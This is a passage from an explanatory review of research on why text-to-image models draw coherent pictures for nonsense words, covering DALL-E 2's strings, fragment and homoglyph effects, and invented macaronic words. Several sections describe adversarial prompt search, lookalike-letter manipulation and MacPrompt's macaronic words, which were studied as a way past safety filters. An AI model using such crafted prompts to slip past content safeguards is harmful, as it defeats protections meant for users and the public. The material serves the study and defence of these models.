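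Simonen and colleagues also tried random strings of characters, which often triggered default images. They left these strings out of the main study because people rarely type them hoping for a meaningful picture.

In a follow-up test relevant to DALL-E 2, they added styles such as cubism and oil on canvas to "kinkku", Finnish for ham, which triggers a default image unrelated to the word. The style changed but the motif stayed the same. Daras and Dimakis had taken the same behaviour in the bird string as a sign that it corresponds to a visual concept, but the "kinkku" test shows that an unrelated default image can behave this way too.

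In longer prompts, Midjourney mostly drew the words it recognized, and the default image disappeared. This resembles Daras's distinction between easy and hard contexts. A nonsense string may control the picture when used alone but be overridden when the prompt also contains real words.

To find out whether default images occur in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected prompts from Midjourney's public Discord channels between July 2022 and March 2025. They kept prompts of up to 25 characters, which left 189,432 prompts and 757,728 images. A program grouped images whose CLIP embeddings were very close, then removed groups whose prompts shared words or had similar meanings. This left 4,715 groups with 36,243 images, just under 5% of the total. The 5% is a rough figure even for short prompts, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after looking at more than 100 groupings and present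 the groups as candidates.

None of the ten default images from the first study appeared in this larger collection, probably because the first study used a single seed, whereas most users get a random one. When the researchers varied the seed for one prompt, they got different default images that shared only some motifs. Part of the similarity among the 520 pictures therefore came from their shared starting noise.

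This makes default images a poor explanation for the bird string, which produced birds in all ten pictures even though chance affected each one separately. The published strings also produced different subjects, including vegetables, birds, bugs and seafood, so DALL-E 2 can't have been returning a single stock picture. It could still have defaulted to a handful of subjects when given nonsense. Birds were among the most common motifs in Midjourney's default images, and food appeared repeatedly in the AI Weirdness tests.

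A small user study in the same work shows how easily people see a match between a picture and a prompt. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people four pictures with prompts and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One prompt described a woman with a black raven on her head. The researchers had generated the picture with "Greagoft" in place of "raven", but participants saw the original wording. They rated it 4.9 on average, compared with 4.6 for a picture generated from an unaltered prompt. Satisfaction was much lower, at 2.6, for a picture where the researchers had replaced "leaves and flowers" with a nonsense word and the missing content was more noticeable. A plain default image averaged 2.4.

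The exact averages don't mean much because there was only one picture of each kind. But participants were satisfied with a raven that nobody had asked the model to draw, which casts doubt on judgments made by people who know what a picture is supposed to show.

### What a sound test needs

A good test would treat the two claims separately, because they need different comparisons.

To test whether certain strings have a stable subject, experimenters would compare them with other nonsense. They would write down the candidate strings before generating any images from them, and add random strings of the same length with similar tokens. They would then generate many images from each string, using different seeds, and ask people who don't know which string produced which image to say what each one shows. The claim would gain support if images from the same candidate string were said to show the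 same subject more often than images from the same random string. The analysis would count strings instead of images because all the images from one string share an embedding, so a hundred of them provide a lot of evidence about that string but very little about nonsense in general.

Researchers also need to choose the contexts in advance. A short list would be enough, such as a photograph, a painting, a cartoon, a 3D render and a sentence that mentions another animal. They could test "bird" or "bug" in the same contexts for comparison.

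A matching test could check the claim that the writing fits the scene. Someone who doesn't know the scenes would read one string from a picture of each of 20 scenes, and the model would generate a set of images from each string. Judges would then choose which of the 20 scenes each set came from. Without a real link, they should get about one right, and the chance of four or more is about 2%. A general tendency to generate food can't produce a good score, because judges who assign every plate of food to the scene with the farmers will be right at most once. Obvious misspellings such as "waeles" would need a separate count, because they could produce a real match without any hidden vocabulary.

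No published study has done this for DALL-E 2's strings. Fraser's study comes closest to testing whether each string consistently produces the same subject, with random controls and 16 seeds per string. But it used only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one form of prompt, and a program did the scoring, so no independent person judged whether the pictures showed the same thing. It also included none of the strings Daras and Dimakis published.

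Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) did use blind judging in *Kiki or Bouba?*, but they were studying a different question. They asked whether image models share the human habit of matching "kiki" to spiky shapes and "bouba" to round ones. They built 648 nonsense words by a fixed rule, half from letters that people associate with sharpness ("kitaki") and half from letters associated with roundness ("bodubo"), and had Stable Diffusion make several images for each. A randomly chosen "sharp" word scored higher than a randomly chosen "round" one on an automatic measure of sharpness 74% of the time.

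They then showed people pairs of pictures and pairs of words and asked which picture went with which word. For "kiki" and "bouba", 100 participants were right 73% of the time. For random pairs from the larger list, 75 participants were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect is real but small, and it concerns the general shape of an object. Making an object slightly spikier is a much weaker effect than producing birds ten times out of ten.

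## Why would a model draw something definite for a word that does not exist?

A text-to-image model can draw a clear picture from a nonsense word because its image network learned from real pictures and has to draw something for every embedding. It is harder to explain why one string keeps producing the same subject, as "Apoploe vesrreaitais" did with birds.

According to *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, Daras and Dimakis suggested that DALL-E 2 had formed an internal language whose rules may not make sense to people. If so, pictures that look unrelated could share something that people don't recognize. The idea is hard to test because any set of pictures would fit it. The other explanations start from patterns in the training captions and pictures, and most make testable predictions.

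### Fragments shared with bird names

The best-known explanation of the bird string is based on how the tokenizer splits it. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* suggests that "apoploe" may split into "apo", "plo" and "e". Millière noticed that the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae (the swifts) and Ploceidae (the weavers), start with tokens that also occur in "Apoploe", and he thought this might explain at least part of the link to birds. CLIP's tokenizer marks only the ends of words, so "plo" can be the same token in the middle of "Apoploe" as at the start of "Ploceidae".

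A word fragment can pick up a meaning from the rare words that contain it. Common words have their own tokens, so a fragment like "plo" mostly appears as a token in words too rare to have their own. If many of those rare words are bird names, the encoder will learn to associate "plo" with birds. Nobody seems to have checked whether many of them are bird names. OpenAI's training captions are not public, but someone could count how often tokens like "plo" occur in bird captions in a public dataset such as LAION-5B.

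The family name "Apodidae" alone produced a bird in only about 1 picture in 10, whereas the two family names together produced birds 10 times out of 10. If a piece of "Apodidae" is enough to produce birds, one would expect the whole name to do at least as well.

One possible explanation is that weak hints add up. Suppose 1% of the pictures for obscure prompts show birds anyway, or odds of 1 to 99. "Apodidae" raises the odds to 1 to 9, a factor of 11. If "Ploceidae" is an equally strong and independent hint, the two names together give odds of 121 to 99, or birds in 55% of pictures. With a starting rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 92%. So two names that seldom produce birds alone could produce them nearly every time together, if birds are very rare to begin with or "Ploceidae" is the stronger hint. A count for "Ploceidae" alone would help to test this explanation.

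The other possible explanation is that the look of the whole string affects the image. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" resembles a Latin species name, and Millière found that invented words of that kind tend to produce images of living things. This would explain why the string produces an animal, but not why the animal is a bird.

Both explanations could be true. The Latin look could narrow the subject to living things, and the fragments could narrow it further to birds. An experiment could separate the two effects by replacing "apo" and "plo" with the opening fragments of two fish families and leaving the rest of the string unchanged. If the model drew fish instead of birds, the fragments would be responsible. If it drew a mixture of animals, the Latin look would account for the animals, and the original fragments would probably account for the birds.

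A Twitter user quoted in *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* applied the idea to the bug string, suggesting that half of the training examples containing its fragments might have been about bugs and the other half about various other animals. That would explain why only about half of the string's pictures showed bugs. But the user devised this theory to fit the result, and nobody has identified the fragments or the words they come from.

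### Landing between known words

Nonsense strings often have embeddings that no real word has. The image network's output for such a string depends on whether that output changes gradually between the embeddings of real words.

Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, tested this with Stable Diffusion. They took 1,000 common English nouns for things that are easy to picture and drew 1,000 random pairs from them. For each pair, they computed the text encoder's output for "a photo of a ..." with each noun, then mixed the two outputs:

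e = r × e_A + (1 − r) × e_B

With r = 0.5, the result is the exact midpoint between the two nouns. At this stage the researchers passed the mixture directly to the image network, without a typed prompt. They generated ten pictures per pair and used CLIP to judge which of the two concepts each picture showed. They counted a concept as present if it appeared in at least two of the ten pictures, and a pair as blended if at least two pictures showed both concepts.

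| Share of noun A in the mixture | A present | B present | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 100% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 27% | 26% |

The 62% at the midpoint comes from 116 pairs. Over all mixtures, the figure was 39%. Some blends showed both things in one scene, such as a calf in a cave. Others gave one thing the texture of the other. For example, "armour" and "spider" produced an armoured spider. For 86% of pairs at the midpoint, each thing appeared in at least two pictures, though the two were not always in the same picture.

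The exact percentages depend on the automatic judge. If it wrongly detected a given concept in 5% of pictures, and the errors were independent, it would make at least two such mistakes in 9% of sets of ten pictures. Some of the 15% in the top row could therefore be false detections. The rise towards the middle is much too large for such errors to explain.

Stable Diffusion evidently draws definite pictures for positions that belong to no word, and those pictures resemble what the words on either side describe. This fits the bug string rather well, because a string that landed among the words for several kinds of small animal should produce bugs in some pictures and other animals in the rest.

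But these midpoints came from averaging two words, which CLIP's text encoder doesn't do when someone types gibberish like the nonsense words in the dispute. It may put such a string far from every noun. Checking this would require computing each string's embedding and listing the real words closest to it. Until someone does that, saying that a string "landed near birds" mostly restates the observation that it produces birds.

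### Placing an invented word by its sound

The same Japanese research group built a system that deliberately puts invented words between real ones. People who hear an unfamiliar word often think of words that sound like it, and the group wanted an image generator to do something similar.

The basic component is a version of CLIP that accepts pronunciations, which Matsuhira, Hirayama and colleagues (2023) described in *IPA-CLIP*. It represents each speech sound by its features in the International Phonetic Alphabet, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate and where in the mouth the speaker makes the sound. The list of numbers for a sound is a weighted sum of lists for its features:

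p = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N

Here x is how strongly the sound has each feature, and each w is a list of numbers learned in training. The sounds p and b differ only in the vibration of the vocal cords, so they share every term except the one for that vibration.

To train the new encoder, the researchers used a dictionary to turn English sentences into phonetic symbols. They then adjusted the encoder until it gave each pronunciation nearly the same embedding as CLIP's text encoder gave the written sentence. The encoder thus learned to place "bridge" by its sound. The invented word "Britch" sounds almost the same, so its embedding should be close to that of "bridge", while the embedding of "Brish" should be further away.

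For the 2024 study, Matsuhira and colleagues retrained this encoder on 5,496 nouns and noun phrases, each appearing about equally often. The earlier training captions had mentioned calves more often than caves, and the invented word "calve", pronounced to rhyme with "have", had always ended up next to "calf". After the retraining, the two closest words to "calve" were "calf" and "cave". For "broin" they were "brain" and "bone", and for "blour" they were "flower" and "flour".

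Stable Diffusion needs a list of numbers for every token position, but the encoder produces only a single summary embedding. The program therefore looks up the real words closest to the invented one, finds the weighted combination of their summary embeddings that best reproduces the invented word's, and applies the same weights to the real words' full outputs. The picture comes from this explicit mixture of real words.

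The researchers tried this on 242 invented English words. Between 55% and 71% of them produced blends of their two closest nouns, depending on how many real words were in the mixture. Mixing 1,000 words gave the 71% figure but also made the pictures very abstract, and the researchers suspected that the automatic judge had misclassified abstract shapes. Mixing 200 words gave 62%.

These results support the "in between" explanation less than they seem to. The researchers kept only invented words that were about equally far from their two closest nouns, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a point can be equally far from two words without lying between them. More importantly, the system needed an encoder built to respond to sound. Matsuhira and colleagues found in their 2023 paper that the ordinary CLIP text encoder treats nonsense words less phonetically than theirs does. So if a string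 typed into DALL-E 2 ends up near a real word, similar spelling is a more likely reason than similar sound.

### Spiky and round letters

Single letters may also have some influence. In the "kiki" and "bouba" experiment, Stable Diffusion's pictures were on average slightly spikier for words like "kitaki" than for words like "bodubo".

Alper and Averbuch-Elor built the "sharp" words from the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x and the vowels e and i. The "round" words used b, d, g, m, n and l with o and u, and the letter a could appear in either kind. Every word had three syllables, the last repeating the first. To score the words, they chose ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and ten such as "round" and "plump", and subtracted one group's embeddings from the other's:

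w = (sum of the sharp adjectives) − (sum of the round adjectives)

A word's score is the cosine similarity between w and the word's embedding. For Stable Diffusion, this is the average embedding of the pictures the model made from the word. For CLIP, it is the text embedding, which requires no pictures. A random sharp word outscored a random round one 77% of the time in CLIP, slightly more often than in Stable Diffusion. The text encoder alone is therefore enough to produce the effect.

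They also reversed the comparison and looked for real English nouns that resembled each class of nonsense word. In Stable Diffusion's images, the nouns closest to the round class included "butterball", "yolk" and "doughboy", and those closest to the sharp class included "shard", "kite" and "hexagon". English seems to use somewhat different letters for round and angular things, and the encoder could have learned this from ordinary captions. Memorized accounts of the psychology experiment are a less likely source, because the experiment is poorly represented in the LAION data and Stable Diffusion produced nothing coherent for prompts that referred to it.

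Later studies mostly asked the question the other way round, by giving a model a shape and seeing which invented name it preferred. The results were much weaker:

- Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, tested four models on 17 pairs of shapes. Two of them, BLIP2 and ViLT, showed no effect. CLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed one when they had to pick a single best syllable, but CLIP's effect disappeared when the researchers looked at the probabilities of all the syllables. Asked to make up two-syllable names, GPT-4o answered "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for a jagged shape and 13 times for a curved one.
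- Loakman, Li and Lin (2024), in *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, showed GPT-4, Gemini Pro and LLaVA pictures of spiky and rounded objects. With most pairs of names, the models agreed with the majority of ten people no more often than chance. They did better with names for large and small things, where GPT-4 agreed with people more than 90% of the time for some pairs.
- Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, tested two versions of CLIP with ten different prompts. Both matched real adjectives to the shapes about 80% of the time, but invented words were mostly at chance. The models tended to pick the same few labels whatever the picture.

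These findings are more compatible with the original result than they seem. A slight tendency towards spikiness can show up in an average over hundreds of words and still be too small to determine which of many labels best fits an outline. Also, the relevant direction for an image generator is from word to picture.

It is doubtful that the models connect sounds with shapes as people do. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe a replication by Iida and Funakura (2024) in which Japanese models didn't show the expected effect, even though Japanese speakers show it strongly. Japanese has many words like "pocha-pocha", meaning chubby, in which p goes with roundness, so this result would be expected if models learn from the vocabulary of their training language. However, Alper and Averbuch-Elor report positive results for a multilingual image generator in four languages.

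Whichever side is right, letter patterns of this kind only make an object a little rounder or more angular, so they can't explain why a nonsense string produces birds.

### One foreign letter

A single letter can have a much larger effect if it comes from another script. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced ordinary letters with lookalikes. The Latin A, Greek Α and Cyrillic А look the same on most screens, but Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, gives each a different number. A byte-based tokenizer therefore receives different input for each.

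Given the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" with an ordinary A, DALL-E 2 drew cities in various styles of architecture. When the A was replaced with the Greek capital alpha, which looks the same, all four pictures showed traditional Greek architecture, and two of them looked like Athens. The Scandinavian Å produced cities by the water. The prompt didn't mention a country, and the changed word was only an article.

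Stable Diffusion behaved similarly, though sometimes less clearly. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, while a Korean one strongly affected people's appearance. The Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect of the five the researchers measured.

Several pieces of evidence point to the text encoder as the cause. In CLIP's embedding space, characters from the same script form clusters. Adding the difference between the embeddings of Korean and Latin characters to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt made the pictures Korean in style, although the text was unchanged. When only the text encoder was retrained to give prompts with lookalike letters nearly the same embedding as the ordinary versions, almost all of the effect disappeared from Stable Diffusion. This is stronger evidence of a cause than anyone has for the DALL-E 2 strings.

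The researchers also tested how closely CLIP links characters from each script with words for the corresponding culture. They repeated the test on M-CLIP, a text encoder trained on about a hundred languages. The effect size below is the gap between two groups of words, measured in standard deviations.

| Script | Effect size in CLIP | Effect size in M-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
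| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five effects were statistically significant in CLIP, but none were in M-CLIP. This is probably because Greek letters are rare in mostly English captions, and the pictures they accompany often show something Greek. In captions from a hundred languages, Greek letters appear with pictures of all kinds of things, so they are a weak clue to what a picture shows.

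The same reasoning applies to word fragments. A piece of text strongly affects the picture if it is rare in the training captions and nearly always occurs with the same kind of thing. The fragment explanation works only if this is true of "apo" and "plo", and the lookalike letters show that CLIP can learn such associations.

The same character can mean different things to different models. The letter ọ, with a dot below, occurs in Vietnamese and in several African languages. It produced Vietnamese features in DALL-E 2 and African ones in Stable Diffusion. The two systems use different versions of CLIP, and their image networks learned from different data, so an ambiguous character could easily produce different results in each. The same could happen with an ambiguous fragment.

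### Odd prompts found by search

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the strings are adversarial examples. If so, their apparent meanings are accidents of how the text encoder divides up its input, and nothing in the training captions explains them. One way to judge this idea is to look at strings found by searching for such accidents.

In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023), Maus, Wong and colleagues used a program to search for four-token prompts that make Stable Diffusion draw a chosen kind of thing. A separate image classifier scored the pictures from each prompt, and the program used the scores to choose the next prompt. It could try up to 5,000 prompts per target. A search succeeded if the classifier ranked the target first for most of five pictures.

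With no restriction on the tokens, the better of two search methods succeeded for 18.5% of 400 everyday categories and 42% of 150 broader ones. The program was free to use the name of the thing itself, which makes these results less impressive. The other method succeeded for only 1.5% and 12.7%. The success rates therefore depend partly on the quality of the search, and a better program might find prompts for many more categories.

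A harder test excluded related words. For each target, the researchers checked about 50,000 tokens one at a time and banned any that alone led the classifier to give the target a probability above about 5%. The search still succeeded for 7 of 12 everyday categories and 12 of 20 broader ones.

These rates are higher than those in the easier test only because the researchers chose the 32 categories from those the program had already solved. If the chosen categories are typical of the solved ones, and the unsolved ones would have stayed unsolved, the overall rates would be roughly 11% (18.5% × 58%) and 25% (42% × 60%).

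The prompt "louisiana argon hilton deta" produced lizards, although the classifier detected no lizard in the pictures for any of the four tokens alone. As with the two bird families, the effect came from the combination. When the researchers put the found tokens "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" in front of the ordinary prompt "a picture of the ocean", Stable Diffusion drew aircraft. Some of these words have a recognizable link to aircraft, since Pegasus flies and the Second World War calls up pictures of planes. At least in this case, the program seems to have found several weak hints that add up, and no deep flaw in the encoder is needed to explain the result.

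A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token prompts, so it isn't surprising that some nonsense prompts produce pictures of lizards by chance. But Daras and Dimakis found the DALL-E 2 strings by hand, and a search that small could hardly find rare accidents. Strings that consistently produce the same subject would have to be fairly common, which fits better with the idea that their fragments and letters carry ordinary associations than with chance.

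Language models can also give definite responses to gibberish. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used a search program to find strings of 20 tokens that make a chatbot produce a chosen sentence word for word. This worked for 66% of sentences from Wikipedia with the chatbot Vicuna-7B. The strings look random, but many contain visible hints of the chosen sentence. One that produced a sentence about a genus of worms included the words "genus" and "family" and a piece of the worm's name.

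These prompts were fragile. Removing a single token cut the success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation cut it to below 3%. They are not quite comparable to prompts for pictures, because one wrong word spoils an exact sentence, while any bird will do for a picture of a bird. Still, the results give some idea of how a string behaves when a program has tuned its parts to each other.

The bird string held up better and still produced birds when the prompt asked for another style. The bug string was more fragile and lost its bugs in Hilton's 3D renders. Adding words is a milder test than removing tokens, and nobody has published a count of the results when each token of the bird string is removed. But Snoswell's experience with deleting characters also suggests that the parts of such strings contribute separately.

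### Which explanation fits which string

No single explanation covers all the strings. The table gives the most likely one for each, along with what counts against it or remains unknown.

| String | Result | Most likely explanation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Birds, 10 out of 10 | Fragments of bird names, helped by the Latin look | "Apodidae" alone seldom gives birds |
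| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Bugs in about half, otherwise other creatures | A position among several kinds of animal | Nobody has published its closest words |
| Te at Ecnge | Mostly tea | A misspelling of "tea" | Only a few pictures |
| Vicootes | Vegetables in some contexts | Unclear | No obvious source, and food may be common for nonsense |
| tiboer | Sports, about 4 out of 10 | Possibly chance | Nobody has published a baseline for sports |
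| wtxmtb (Stable Diffusion) | Pictures that clearly belong together | Unclear, perhaps its tokens | No known related word |
| kitaki and similar words | Slightly spikier objects | Letter patterns in English vocabulary | Weak or absent in tests that start from a shape |
| louisiana argon hilton deta (Stable Diffusion) | Lizards | Several weak hints, found by search | Only one of the words has an obvious link to lizards |

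The fragment explanation is the strongest for the bird string because it points to particular words that anyone can look up. It still has the problem of hindsight, because biologists have named many families of animals and plants, and someone who already knows that a string produces birds can search bird families for a match. A fairer test would be to predict the subjects of new strings from their tokens before generating the pictures.

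A nonsense word's resemblance to a real one may not explain what a model draws, because with enough languages and Latin names to choose from, almost any string will resemble something relevant. "Vicootes", for example, starts and ends with the same letters as "vegetables", and one could probably find a plant whose name contains "vico" or "cootes".

Fragments could also explain why the writing in DALL-E 2's pictures sometimes matches the scene. Bach described DALL-E 2 as producing letters and features of letters and piecing them together, which works better for images than for text. A picture of a vegetable stall might then contain mangled pieces of words that appear on real vegetable stalls. When someone types those pieces back in, the text encoder could link some of them to vegetables, for the same reason that it links a misspelled word to the correct one. The match between writing and scene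 would then be real but unreliable, and it should be best where the writing still looks like the original word.

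## How are nonsense words built to order?

If fragments of words carry associations, a person should be able to get a particular picture by choosing the right fragments. In August 2022, two months after Daras and Dimakis posted their paper, Millière, a researcher at Columbia University, described two ways to do this. Macaronic prompting, which he named after an old term for text that mixes languages, joins pieces of words for the same thing in several languages. Evocative prompting uses invented words that only look like a familiar kind of word, such as the Latin name of a species.

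People also mix languages within words. In Pakistan, for instance, some speakers attach Urdu suffixes to English nouns. These speakers want others to understand them, whereas Millière wanted words that would look like gibberish to people and still make a model produce a chosen picture.

### Which foreign words work in the first place

A macaronic word can only work if the model draws roughly the right thing for the foreign words it comes from. Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, measured this for 193 nouns in seven languages. They put each noun into a translation of "a photograph of ..." and had the model make ten pictures. Then they compared those pictures with the ten for the English noun, using CLIP's image embeddings:

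score = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(picture i for the foreign noun, picture j for the English noun)

With n = 10, this is the average cosine similarity over 100 pairs of pictures. The table gives the average over all nouns, multiplied by 100.

| Language | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 76 |
| Spanish | 55 | 54 |
| German | 54 | 51 |
| Chinese | 44 | 34 |
| Indonesian | 42 | 37 |
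| Japanese | 42 | 31 |
| Hebrew | 36 | 29 |

The English row compares the English pictures with each other, so it is a practical ceiling. Hebrew can serve as a rough floor because the models mostly failed at it. For the Hebrew word for "eye", DALL-E 2 kept drawing desert or Mediterranean scenery. With Spanish and German nouns, DALL-E 2 scores about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling, and Stable Diffusion 2 about halfway.

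Saxon and Wang also found that a noun that works in Spanish tends to work in German too. This helps anyone joining pieces from both languages, because the pieces will often both work or both fail.

Other languages may provide few useful pieces for building nonsense words. When Simonen and colleagues typed the Tagalog words for child, dog and fire into Midjourney, they got overlapping sets of stock pictures. Pieces of those words would hardly work better than the whole words.

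### Four words for birds

Millière's first example starts from the words for birds in German (Vögel), Italian (uccelli), French (oiseaux) and Spanish (pájaros). He looked at how CLIP's tokenizer splits these words, took some of the resulting tokens and joined them:

ucc (uccelli) + oise (oiseaux) + gel (Vögel) + jaros (pájaros) = uccoisegeljaros

DALL-E 2 drew birds for this word.

The tokenizer splits the new word afresh. The c at the end of "ucc" now stands next to the o of "oise", and because "co" is a common pair in English, the tokenizer may well join them. "Gel" has moved from the end of a word to the middle, so it can't produce the same token as in "vogel". The obvious explanation, that the text encoder receives four tokens that appeared in its training captions about birds, is therefore probably too simple.

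Millière found that he didn't have to respect the token boundaries. He cut the four words in arbitrary places to make "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", which produced images of birds just as well. The encoder can evidently handle some damage to a foreign word, much as it can handle a misspelled English one.

Using several languages should help if each piece is a weak hint, because hints can add up, as they may for the names of the two bird families. For example, with the same starting odds of 1 to 99, each piece might independently multiply the odds by 10 (an invented figure).

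| Pieces | Odds of a bird | Share of pictures with birds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% |

However, a single strong piece would explain the results equally well. "Oisvogajaro" contains all of the Spanish "pájaro" except its first letter and the accent, and "voiscellpajaraux" contains "pajar". One could test this by replacing the other pieces with random letters and checking whether the model still produces birds. Millière doesn't report such a test.

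### Butterflies, rabbits and cliffs

Millière made a table of further examples, of which these are three. The division into pieces is sometimes ambiguous because neighbouring words share letters.

| Subject | German, Italian, French, Spanish | Macaronic word | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | Schmetterling, farfalla, papillon, mariposa | farpapmaripterling | far + pap + marip + terling |
| Rabbit | Kaninchen, coniglio, lapin, conejo | coniglapkaninc | conig + lap + kaninc |
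| Cliff | Klippe, scogliera, falaise, acantilado | falaiscoglieklippantilado | falai + scoglie + klipp + antilado |

Some other words in the table are less impressive because they could work simply as misspelled English. "Educbildacion", for education, starts with the same four letters as the English word, and "insekafetti", for bugs, resembles "insect". "Feuerpompbomber", for firefighter, ends in "bomber", an English word for a military aircraft. It still worked, so the rest of the word seems to have outweighed the misleading ending.

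Millière printed DALL-E 2's pictures for eight of the words in the table. He states that he didn't pick the pictures by hand and describes them as highly consistent. He had also named each subject before generating anything, unlike Daras and Dimakis with their bird string. Chance is very unlikely to explain the eight matches. If the words had no link to their subjects, someone matching the eight sets of pictures to the eight subjects would have a 1 in 40,320 (1/8!) chance of getting them all right. A general tendency to draw birds or food for nonsense can't explain the cliffs, planes and firefighters either.

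But Millière doesn't report how often the method works or how many words he tried for each subject. Choosing the pictures at random doesn't remove the bias if he chose the words because they worked. If only one macaronic word in four worked, someone who tried ten for a subject would still have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of finding at least one that did. He also shows few pictures per word. He shows four for "uccoisegeljaros", and even four birds out of four would be compatible with a true rate as low as 40%.

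He also included no control strings, such as random letters of the same length or pieces of four foreign words with unrelated meanings. This hardly matters for cliffs and firefighters, but it matters more for birds because they were among the most common motifs in Midjourney's default images.

Another study accidentally supports the basic idea. Fraser built "skogum" from English sound clusters, without considering other languages, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew forests and other nature scenes for it. "Skog" is Swedish for forest. "Skogum" had a perfect consistency score. Fraser excluded the word from the main findings as contaminated, but it is rather good evidence for macaronic words because nobody was trying to get a forest.

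### Putting the words into sentences

Millière then used macaronic words as nouns in English sentences and reports "some success". DALL-E 2 produced an image of a lizard devouring a butterfly from the prompt "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling", with "digital art" added, according to Discover Magazine's *Made-Up Words Trick AI Text-To-Image Generators*. The first invented word combines parts of the words for lizard Eidechse, lucertola, lagarto and lézard. The second rearranges parts of the words for butterfly.

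Like the picture of birds eating bugs, this is weak evidence that the sentence structure mattered. Another sentence described a butterfly landing on a firefighter, which is a less common scene, although butterflies often land on things.

In a third prompt, Millière asked for a hybrid of the lizard and the butterfly. The English words "a fantastical hybrid creature" conveyed much of that request. All of these prompts used English for the verbs, word order and style, and nonsense words only for the nouns. Millière thinks most people would still struggle to guess the scene. That seems right for someone who speaks only English, but a Spanish speaker might well recognize "mariposa" in "maripofarterling".

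The same method works within one language. Millière combined "creepy" and "spooky" into "creepooky", and "happy" and "cheerful" into "happeerful". He expected people to guess the meaning of such words more often than chance, so they are of little use for hiding what a prompt means.

### Counting dogs, cats, birds and cars

In January 2026, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported success rates in *MacPrompt* for macaronic words, which their program assembled automatically from pieces of words in many languages. They were studying how such words get past safety measures, but one of their experiments used harmless objects and an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

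Ye and colleagues used a language model to write 200 prompts about dogs, cats, birds and cars. Their program replaced the object's name with a macaronic word, and an image classifier checked whether the object appeared in the picture.

| Object | In the first picture | In at least one of five pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 96% | 100% |
| Cat | 86% | 98% |
| Bird | 70% | 94% |
| Car | 92% | 100% |

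On average, the object appeared in 86% of first attempts. MMP-Attack, an earlier automated attack designed for objects, scored between 54% and 76% on the same test.

All of the percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50 prompts per object. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 82% for birds and about 86% to nearly 100% for dogs, so the lower figure for birds is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the difference may come from the classifier. It was trained on a dataset called Animals-10, whose ten categories include only one bird, the chicken, so it could easily fail to recognize a sparrow.

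If every bird prompt had a 70% chance of success with each new picture, all five pictures would fail only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), and the chance of even one prompt out of 50 failing completely would be about one in eight. The second column shows that about three prompts (6%) did. So some prompts are persistently bad, and making more pictures from them helps less than one would expect.

These numbers are much better than any Millière published, but they don't show how often a typical macaronic word works, because the program selected words by how well they worked in Stable Diffusion. Someone who joins a few pieces by hand and tries the result once will probably do worse.

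There is also no control for the rest of the prompt. The macaronic word replaced only the object's name, and the other words stayed. If a prompt mentions a leash and a park, Stable Diffusion may draw a dog whatever the missing word is. Running the prompts again with random letters in place of the macaronic words would show how much of the 96% for dogs comes from the context. To compare macaronic words with real ones, it would also help to know how often the classifier finds a dog when the prompt contains the word "dog".

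### Compared with reading words off pictures

Millière considered macaronic words significantly more reliable than Daras and Dimakis's read-back method. He had no counts to support this at the time, but later figures mostly support it. In the read-back tests, only the bird string worked every time, and none of the others with published counts worked in more than about half of the pictures. Even these strings were the most successful ones from a search by Daras and Dimakis.

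For birds, though, the read-back method did at least as well as *MacPrompt*, scoring 10 out of 10, while *MacPrompt* succeeded on 70% of first attempts. The models and judges differed, so the gap doesn't mean much. A string copied from a garbled picture can evidently be linked to its subject as strongly as a word that a program assembled for the purpose.

The main advantage of macaronic words is that their maker can choose the subject. Someone who wanted a word for cliffs might never find one by reading back garbled writing. The macaronic method starts from four words that already mean "cliff", so a few attempts may be enough.

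### Words that only look the part

Evocative words work more loosely. According to Millière, they don't need to contain a meaningful piece of any existing word. He thinks they work because certain combinations of letters are common in the names of one kind of thing. He tried three kinds:

- Mock Latin species names, such as "ceralineus rabaventis", "rygamera pultris" and "bogirus bogirae", produced living things.
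- Mock medicine names, such as "vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen", also worked easily.
- Mock place names produced typical scenery. For "Woldenbüchel", DALL-E 2 drew what looked like a German or Austrian village, for "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town, and for "Beaussoncour" a historic French one.

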